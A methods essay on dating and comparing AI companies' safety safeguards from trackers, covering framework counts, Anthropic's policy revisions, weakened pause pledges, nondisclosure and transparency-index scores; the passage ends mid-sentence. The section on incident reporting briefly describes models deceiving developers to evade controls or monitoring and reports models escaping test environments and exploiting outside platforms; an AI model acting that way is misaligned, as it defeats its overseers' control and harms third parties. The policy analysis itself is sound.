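When the only evidence comes from successive editions of a tracker, the date a safeguard was announced, changed or withdrawn is interval-censored, meaning that the event happened between two checks but its exact date is unknown. Similarly, if a patient tests positive for an infection a year after testing negative, a doctor knows only that the infection began sometime between the two tests.

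Suppose that a tracker looks for bug bounties at five companies in four editions. The companies and results here are invented, and the dates are evidence cut-offs:

| Company | 1 Mar 2024 | 1 Sep 2024 | 1 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | Adoption interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | On or before 1 March 2024 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 March to 1 September 2024 |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 September 2024 to 1 March 2025 |
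| D | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes | 2 March 2024 to 1 March 2025 |
| E | No | No | No | No | After 1 September 2025, if ever |

A majority is three of the five companies. The earliest possible majority date assumes that every company started its bounty on the first day of its interval. A already had one, and B and D would both have started on 2 March 2024, which makes three. The latest possible date assumes that every company started on the last day of its interval. A and B would have had bounties by 1 September 2024, but the third company would not have started until 1 March 2025. The majority date is therefore between 2 March 2024 and 1 March 2025.

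The same method works for any number of companies. If a majority requires *k* companies, the earliest possible date for the majority is the *k*th earliest of the companies' first possible dates, and the latest is the *k*th earliest of their last possible dates.

Better evidence about a single company can narrow the range. If a researcher confirmed that D had no bounty on 1 September 2024, the earliest majority date would move to 2 September 2024 and the range would fall from a year to six months. If the researcher then found that C had launched its bounty on 10 October 2024, the latest date would move to that day and the range would fall to less than six weeks, although the exact start dates for B and D would still be unknown.

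Replacing each interval with its midpoint can be misleading because companies don't spread their announcements evenly over the year. The Future of Life Institute noted, for example, that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached.

The calculation also assumes that a company keeps a safeguard once it has adopted it. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 lasted about two months, so a similar programme could open and close between two editions without appearing in either. A "no" in both editions is therefore good evidence that the company lacked the safeguard on the two cut-off dates, but weaker evidence that it lacked it in the months between.

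### Counting published frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to date than most safeguards because developers publish them. After Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). METR studied three policies in its original August 2024 report and listed twelve in December 2025.

The figure of three is a minimum. METR's report is evidence that the three policies it studied existed by August 2024, but not that every other company lacked one. Treating three as the full count could make adoption over the following sixteen months look faster than it was.

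The December 2025 figure is better supported because METR also lists signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework. The twelve companies that had published one were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. A copy of METR's page from June 2026 still lists twelve, and all the companies with frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition are among them. However, a company outside the nine the institute covers could have published a framework in the first half of 2026 without METR having updated its page.

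Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a different count from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that also happens to be twelve, the number of companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. Because this count covers activity in a single year, it could include a company that revised an old framework and leave out one whose framework had not changed since 2024.

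The share of companies with a framework depends on which companies are in the comparison:

- Among the twenty Seoul signatories, twelve had a framework, or 60%.
- Among the original sixteen signatories, ten had one, or about 63%, because Magic and Nvidia signed later.
- Among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition, five had one, or about 56%.

All three shares are majorities, but the first two measure how many of the companies that agreed to publish a framework had done so, while the third is closer to a measure of the leading developers. The definition of a framework can affect the share more than the choice of companies. METR leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the share of the twenty signatories to 70%.

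It is harder to say when a majority of the original sixteen signatories, meaning at least nine, first had a framework. The Midas Project graded all sixteen shortly after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Six received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, which went to Anthropic. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the project found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

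In February 2025, a majority of ten companies had at least partly met the commitments, but there was no majority in full compliance. These counts don't measure how many companies had published a framework, because a company could partly comply without publishing one or publish one without fully complying. xAI, for example, had only a draft, and The Midas Project named it among the companies that had not met every part of the promise. To date the majority exactly, a researcher would have to look up when each company published and decide whether drafts count. Without those dates, the project's results are compatible with a majority having published by mid-February 2025 but don't establish it.

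### Recording changes and withdrawals

An entry for a safeguard needs space for an end date and for changes along the way. Anthropic's policy is a good example because the company has published nine versions and a changelog. The table gives one important change from each version, with the company's stated reason:

| Version | Effective | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | First version | |
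| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Extended the time limit between full assessments from three months to six | Frequent testing had taken priority over thorough testing |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | It would add unnecessary complexity |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats a security standard must stop | The risks did not warrant that protection |
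| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Made its main safety commitment partly dependent on competitors, and added regular risk reports | One company cannot control the risk from the whole industry |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Stated that it may pause even if the policy does not require it | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside review of risk reports | None in the changelog |
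| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Required it to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

Version numbers are a poor guide to which changes matter. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It disclosed this in the policy's changelog, but the summary on its web page describes version 2.1 as minor updates and mentions only the new commitment that replaced the promise.

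Version 3.0 is the biggest revision and the hardest to trace from the changelog, which only describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. Anthropic's web page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. Readers have to compare the commitments themselves, although a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not be much use.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

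In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, its safeguards fall short of those of competitors that have such a model, and it has strong evidence that all of these competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. These rules don't require Anthropic to wait if a close rival has weak safeguards, although it wrote that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

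Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also argued in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

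Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, reports another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher treats the episode as evidence that voluntary commitments fail when they become burdensome. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index judged that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

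These arguments about whether Anthropic was right to change the policy don't affect the date. A timeline should record that the unconditional commitment ended on 24 February 2026 and that a conditional one replaced it. It should also record the duties Anthropic added that day, including risk reports every three to six months and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

Researchers also need to note which document contains each commitment. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53, and describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. A commitment that Anthropic later drops from one document may still be in the other.

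### The pause pledges at four companies

The Future of Life Institute's finding that four companies weakened or voided their pause pledges does not come with four dates. Other documents supply some of them:

- Anthropic made its pledge conditional on 24 February 2026.
- OpenAI changed its policy on 15 April 2025. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the new framework, it might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.
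- Meta probably changed its pledge between December 2025 and 3 June 2026. In December, METR quoted a promise by Meta to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. By June, the institute's reviewers had evidence that Meta had retreated. The interval is sound only if METR was quoting the current version.
- Google DeepMind's change is harder to place. The institute's report contrasts the current framework with unspecified earlier versions. In December 2025, METR still counted the company among those with conditions for halting development. Either Google DeepMind changed its framework after that, or the two trackers interpreted the same text differently.

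OpenAI's case shows that a count of pledges can miss a pledge being weakened. METR also counted OpenAI in December 2025, eight months after the company had changed its framework, because the framework still contained conditions for halting. METR was measuring whether such conditions existed, while the institute's reviewers were judging whether they had become weaker, so both could be right.

Later statements in favour of a pause don't necessarily restore the old pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these proposals would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify. A timeline should list them as new announcements, separate from promises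 that a company would stop on its own.

### Adaptation or weakening

Companies have good reasons to revise safety policies, since tests go out of date and some early rules turn out to be impractical. In the SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies publish change logs and explain their changes.

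Anthropic's change to its testing schedule shows how much a log can help. When Anthropic extended the limit from three months to six, it explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. Because readers have the old rule, the new rule, the missed deadline and the explanation, they can judge for themselves whether the company just moved a deadline it had missed or learned from a harmless delay. They have much less information about xAI's capability limits.

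A change log is the company's own account, so trackers should record the change in wording and the stated reason for it in separate columns. For example, anyone can compare the two versions of Anthropic's policy and confirm that the limit on time between tests rose from three months to six, but the claim that this was done to improve the quality of testing is Anthropic's explanation. A third column can hold outside criticism. Recording changes this way also prevents the common mistake of treating every loosened rule as a withdrawal. Under version 2.0, Anthropic still had to test its models, but less often.

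Stelling and colleagues add that readers can compare an explicit limit on acceptable risk across versions of a document. Readers can easily see a company raise a limit from 5% to 10%. If the document says only that risks must be "acceptable", the company can accept more risk without changing a word, and comparing versions will not reveal the change.

### When a tracker is scoring an old policy

Companies keep revising their policies during the months trackers take to collect and assess evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% in their 2025 study, the highest score of the twelve companies. Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored in February 2026, so the 34% no longer rates its current policy. The Future of Life Institute dates SaferAI's latest ratings update to July 2026, so a researcher using a SaferAI score should check which version of the policy it covers.

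METR's comparison of frameworks has the same problem. The copy from June 2026 still lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was four versions out of date by then. METR labelled the comparison as a December 2025 version, and it was correct for that month, but it can't support a claim about what Anthropic promised in June.

A developer can change a safeguard in the few weeks between a tracker's evidence cut-off and its publication. xAI dated a new framework 30 June 2026, after the Future of Life Institute's evidence cut-off but before the institute published its index. The institute therefore graded an earlier version, even though the new one probably existed when the index appeared.

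Some parts of a report can also be more recent than others. The institute's report mentions SaferAI's July update, for example, because the cut-off applied only to the evidence reviewers graded, not to the surrounding text. A researcher should therefore record the policy version, evidence cut-off and publication date for each score, but use only the first two to decide what the company's policy was at the time.

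## Allowing for what companies do not disclose

Even with the right documents and dates, a researcher will find nothing about many safeguards. Trackers usually mark these gaps with a zero, a cross or a phrase such as "no information found". Such a mark usually means only that nobody found public evidence of the safeguard, though readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the company lacks it.

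Nondisclosure matters more for some safeguards than for others. A company can't run an open bug bounty without telling people about it, but it could monitor its staff for spies for years without disclosing it.

### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They covered 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, giving 480 company-indicator pairs to score. They stopped gathering evidence on 31 December 2024, so the scores describe the situation in 2024.

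A company got a point only if the researchers found enough documentation from the company itself. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. They first collected each company's main documents, then ran an automated search for every pair with Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the pages it returned. They warn that the search was not exhaustive, partly because companies often retire documents or keep them several layers deep on their websites.

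The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments were:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
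| Reporting of faults by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% |

Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company could have kept the other commitments without publishing any evidence. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies say they support transparency. That is a good reason to use the scores to measure accountability, but the scores still don't measure what the companies were doing.

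Model-weight security is the clearest example. Eleven companies scored zero, but that doesn't necessarily mean they all left their models unprotected. A company has good reason to keep quiet about its defences, since a full description could help an attacker. The researchers accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

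The 17% average in the researchers' summary counts Palantir as a zero for model-weight security. Their detailed tables instead give it full marks by default because, to their knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Similarly, eight of the fourteen companies that got 100% for watermarking did so because they don't develop models that produce audio or images.

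Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Membership earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but this accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the gap. The scores don't show whether the rest of the gap exists because members take more precautions or because they are better at documenting the precautions they take.

### What lies behind each zero

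Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, and the reasons are more useful than the scores. For Adobe, they found no relevant evidence on any of the three model-weight indicators. Meta also got three zeros, but it had said that it intended to introduce a programme to detect insider threats. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for that indicator because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. A timeline should record that no evidence was found for Adobe, that Meta had announced an insider-threat programme, and that Salesforce had reported red-teaming of unclear scope.

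Some pairs were also hard to score. Two authors independently scored all 480 pairs and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it reached agreement. The authors blame the disagreements mainly on ambiguous wording in the commitments and differences in how much detail companies published.

They call this level of agreement substantial, but people often agree on yes-or-no questions by chance. If each scorer had awarded points at random to 53% of the pairs, they would have agreed on about half of them. The actual scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Discussion probably corrected some mistakes, but two informed readers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of the scores, so a difference of one or two indicators between companies means little. The gap between OpenAI,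 with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, with four, is much too large for such disagreement to explain.

### How far silence should lower an estimate

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a safeguard, then searches for evidence and finds none. The more often companies with the safeguard disclose it, the more the researcher should lower the estimate.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 have the safeguard. If 30% of those 100 disclose it, the other 70 stay silent, as do the 100 companies that lack it. About 41% of the 170 silent companies therefore have the safeguard. If 90% disclose it instead, only ten companies with the safeguard stay silent, and they make up about 9% of the 110 silent companies.

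The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(practice | silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Here *p* is the probability before the search that the company has the practice, and *d* is the probability that the search would find a disclosure if it did. The formula assumes that companies never claim to have a safeguard they lack. The table gives the probability that remains after a search finds nothing, for some illustrative values:

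| Probability before the search | *d* = 30% | *d* = 60% | *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |

The bottom row applies to basic security. Almost every large technology company restricts access to its valuable files, so a researcher should start with a high probability that an AI developer does too. A developer's silence about these restrictions should then barely change the estimate, especially as companies often keep such measures secret. The researcher should start with a lower probability that the restrictions would stop a determined thief.

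A researcher has to estimate *d*, but a rough figure is usually enough. One way is to take companies whose safeguards were revealed by other means, such as a leak or a court case, and count how many had already disclosed them. *d* also depends on how thorough the search is. If 90% of companies with a safeguard publish something about it but the search finds only 80% of those publications, *d* is 72%. Finding nothing then lowers a 50% estimate to 22%, rather than to the 9% that would follow if the search found every publication.

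Repeated silence about a practice is weaker evidence of its absence than it seems. Suppose that *d* is 30% and four editions of a tracker all find nothing. If the four searches were independent, the probability that the company has the practice would fall from 50% to about 19%. But a company that keeps a practice secret one year will probably do the same the next year, so the right figure may be much closer to 41%, the result after one search.

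### When silence is informative

Silence is strong evidence that a company lacks a safeguard if the safeguard can't work without publicity or the company would have every reason to publicise it. The evidence is weak if disclosure would be burdensome, risky or forbidden.

Some commitments only require companies to publish something. In the White House study, only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting safety evaluations. A reader can be fairly confident that most of the others had not published everything the commitment asked for, but a company could publish a partial report and still score zero. Microsoft, for example, had published safety results for its Phi-4 model, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

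A company that runs an open bug bounty has to tell outsiders where to report faults and what it will pay. For this reason, Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight companies scored zero on encouraging outside reports. But a company that discloses no bounty may still run a private one whose participants have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The other 14 companies' zeros are weak evidence that they shared nothing, since a company may not have the authority to disclose what it has told a government.

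Researchers can sometimes test a safeguard instead of waiting for the company to describe it. For the forum post *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, the author sent test reports to companies' channels for reporting faults and scored the companies out of 20, as of February 2024. Nvidia got 20, Anthropic 13 and OpenAI 12. In the White House study, Nvidia scored zero on outside reporting, while Anthropic and OpenAI got full marks. The results differ because the post scored the channels for receiving reports, while Wang and colleagues looked for bounties. Nvidia's zero therefore did not mean that outsiders had no way to report a fault.

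### Asking companies directly

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tries to fill some of these gaps with its company survey. According to its Summer 2026 grading sheet on reporting incidents to governments, OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. For xAI and Mistral, the sheet records only that FLI found no information. A tracker can therefore use OpenAI's answer, but not the entries for xAI and Mistral, to mark the start of an adoption interval. OpenAI's answer covers only its own policy, and a company without such a policy may still have to report some incidents by law.

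Of the survey's 35 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, and the rest are split among outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting model weights, so FLI leaves this out of the index instead of scoring it as zero. That avoids treating secrecy as neglect, but a company also gets no credit for protecting its weights well.

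Five of the nine companies answered the survey in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Cumming also reported five participants for the Winter 2025 edition, but they can't have been the same five, because FLI notes that 2026 was the first time xAI failed to submit a response. A researcher should therefore record which companies answered each survey, as well as how many.

The five companies that answered in 2026 also received the five highest overall scores. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them. Answering may also raise a company's score, because it gives reviewers more evidence and is itself an indicator. Both could be true, and readers can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

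This selective response also makes it risky to use the survey to estimate *d*. A researcher could count how many safeguards the five respondents had made public before they answered. But companies that answer surveys are probably more open in other ways too, so the resulting figure would be too high for DeepSeek or Mistral. Using it would treat their silence as stronger evidence of missing safeguards than it is.

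xAI's missing response creates a further difficulty. Its earlier answers are still evidence for the dates when it gave them, but they can't show that a practice continued into 2026. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions. Part of that fall may reflect the loss of survey evidence, so it can't all count as evidence that xAI's practices became worse.

Even if companies answered every question, FLI would have to take their reports on trust, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, the 2026 grading sheet describes Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented" and cites Anthropic's own survey response for this. On its own, such a response shows only that the company reports using a safeguard. FLI also says that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

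FLI publishes companies' survey answers, which gives some protection against dishonesty because employees, former staff and journalists can contradict them. This works best for specific answers. An employee could easily disprove a false claim that the company has a whistleblowing hotline, but would find it much harder to disprove a claim that the company has implemented "most" of a policy. FLI also uses investigative journalism to find practices that companies have not disclosed.

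### What the law makes public

Laws can make silence more informative by requiring companies to disclose what they could previously withhold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the safety frameworks the law requires from large frontier developers must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights. Many companies scored zero on that subject in the White House study.

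All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. If a legal duty raised *d* from 30% to 95%, silence would lower a 50% estimate to about 5%, instead of 41%.

The true effect is likely to be smaller for security. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, so a company can disclose that it protects its model weights without explaining how. The law also doesn't specify how good the protection must be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore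 comply by admitting that it doesn't use a safeguard, which would be useful for a timeline as evidence that the safeguard was absent.

Reports disagree somewhat about how far anyone checks these disclosures. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) describe SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies have the power to verify it. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

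Both descriptions can be right, because the power to investigate claims doesn't mean that every claim is routinely checked. For now, disclosures under SB 53 are still self-disclosures, but they deserve somewhat more trust than a voluntary blog post because companies face legal penalties for breaking the rules. California may go further. In a November press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), officials proposed mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and deployment. The governor had also recently signed laws that create a framework for outside verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

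### What only the authorities receive

Incident reports mostly go to governments. The Future of Life Institute summarises the deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours after they establish, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

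Researchers will see few of these reports. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. A lack of public reports under SB 53 is therefore very weak evidence that a company has had no incidents.

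Many incidents may not qualify for a report in the first place. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
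- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A model could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Two months later, California's governor cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The governor's proposals include wider incident reporting.

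Companies' 2026 documents show a similar division between public and private information. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of February 2026 describes how staff identify a reportable incident, assemble a response team and notify the authorities. The public can read about the procedure but won't necessarily see the resulting reports. In its latest framework, Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report if that model is involved in a major incident. But when Meta assesses the catastrophic risks of using a model internally, it plans to give the authorities a summary only "as appropriate".

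The EU code also asks signatories to include system prompts in the reports they prepare on their models. Yet in June 2026 FLI found no public system prompts for the main models of three signatories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral. These companies may have given regulators information that a tracker can't see. The opposite mistake is to treat a legal duty as proof of compliance. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the FLI sheet on incident reporting describes what Chinese law requires, but not whether the companies have reported anything.

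A researcher also has to check when each law applies and to whom. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI by October 2026. But a law may take effect long after it is enacted, and a company that discloses nothing before the effective date has not breached it.

### New disclosures of old practices

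Disclosure laws can also make old safeguards look new. Imagine that ten companies have monitored for insider threats since 2023, but only three have said so. Then, from January 2026, a law requires all ten to describe their security. A timeline based on first disclosures would show adoption jumping from 30% to 100% in a month, although no company had changed what it did.

The correct adoption date for the seven newly visible companies is "on or before January 2026", because their earlier silence doesn't show that they hadn't yet adopted the safeguard. The same applies to Anthropic's incident procedure. The compliance framework shows that Anthropic had described the procedure by February 2026, but some version may have existed for years.

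Other evidence can sometimes narrow the interval. The new document may give a start date, or an archived job advertisement may show that the company was already hiring for the work. An earlier statement that the company did not have the safeguard is especially valuable. If in 2027 OpenAI publishes a policy on notifying governments, its survey answer will let a researcher date the change to after spring 2026. The 2026 index will not help to show whether a similar policy from xAI is new.

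## Comparing scores across editions and between trackers

Tracker scores are a tempting measure of progress because they reduce many entries to one number per company. But a score can rise or fall even if no company changes what it does, for any of these reasons:

- The tracker adds, drops or rewrites indicators.
- It sets a stricter standard for the same indicator.
- It accepts different kinds of evidence, or searches more thoroughly.
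- It covers different companies, which changes the average but not any one company's score.
- Different people do the scoring.
- The weights change. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index choose their own, so this can happen without any announcement.

Several of these changes affected the Foundation Model Transparency Index between 2023 and 2025, and its authors documented them unusually well.

### The rise and fall of the transparency index

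The index covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Most concern openness about matters such as training data, but some concern safeguards, including bug bounties and outside risk evaluation. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

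| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who prepared the reports | Index team | Companies | Companies (7) and index team (6) |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the 2023 indicators and thresholds to allow clear comparisons, so changed criteria can't explain the rise in scores. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to this. New information accounted for about half of all points at AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

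The rise in scores reflected a real increase in transparency, since the public knew more afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence that companies had changed their practices. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, which may have been true all along.

The fall in 2025 has more possible causes, including stricter scoring rules. The 2024 edition had already suggested raising the thresholds because most developers satisfied many of the indicators. Previously, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that says outsiders can reproduce its tests must now publish the code and prompts.

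However, some changes made points easier to earn. A company can now earn a point by admitting that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it. It also only has to list the five largest data sources. The rewrite probably lowered scores overall, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. The team wrote reports for six companies that did not, with help from an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources as the human researchers. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. A more thorough search could therefore raise a company's score without any new disclosure.

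Companies could also respond to their draft scores. These exchanges raised final scores by 9.7 points on average, so a company that ignores its draft may score lower than it could have.

### Matching the companies and the evidence

The obvious fix is to compare only companies that appear in both editions. Nine companies appear in both 2024 and 2025, and scores fell for seven of them and rose for two. Wan and colleagues give the change for eight, and Stanford CRFM says the score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by less than ten points. These figures are enough to calculate the average change to within a point.

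The reports can be matched as well. All nine companies prepared their own in 2024, but the index team had to prepare those for Anthropic and Mistral in 2025. Leaving out these two gives a third comparison:

| Companies compared | Change in average, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | Down 17 points |
| The nine in both editions | Down 5 to 6 points |
| The seven that prepared their own reports both times | Down 1 to 2 points |

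About two thirds of the fall in the headline score therefore came from changes in which companies were scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies that left had averaged more than 60.

The small change in the last row is an average of large changes in opposite directions, including rises of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer and falls of 29 at Meta and 14 at OpenAI. Scores fell at five of the seven companies. Leaving out companies that stopped submitting reports may also hide some of the decline that the index is meant to detect. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, partly because its 2024 flagship model had openly available weights and its 2025 flagship did not.

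In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. Some of this gap must come from the reports, which can contain facts that outsiders would never find. To check for other differences, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on inherently public information, such as open weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, against 3.5 for the rest. So the companies that prepared reports were more open anyway, but by a smaller margin than in the full scores.

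Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |
| Average | 36 | 43 | +7 |

All six companies' scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Their average went up by seven points over the two years, but only because of gains by AI21 Labs and Amazon. The other four lost six points on average, so the higher overall average does not show a general improvement in transparency.

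The paper also gives Anthropic's 2025 score as both 46 and 43, and Meta's as both 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 produce the published average of 40.69. Recalculating averages is a quick way to catch errors like this.

### Rescoring on the same indicators

Comparing the same companies across editions doesn't remove the effect of stricter indicators. That would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, or the 2025 reports against the old ones. Wan and colleagues did not publish such a rescoring. They matched the companies and examined how disclosures had changed on the nine unchanged indicators, but they gave examples rather than a matched score.

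A score based on nine indicators would have been fragile anyway. Each would be worth 11 points out of 100, and the nine may not be typical of the rest. Reading the disclosures is more informative, and it revealed several clear regressions:

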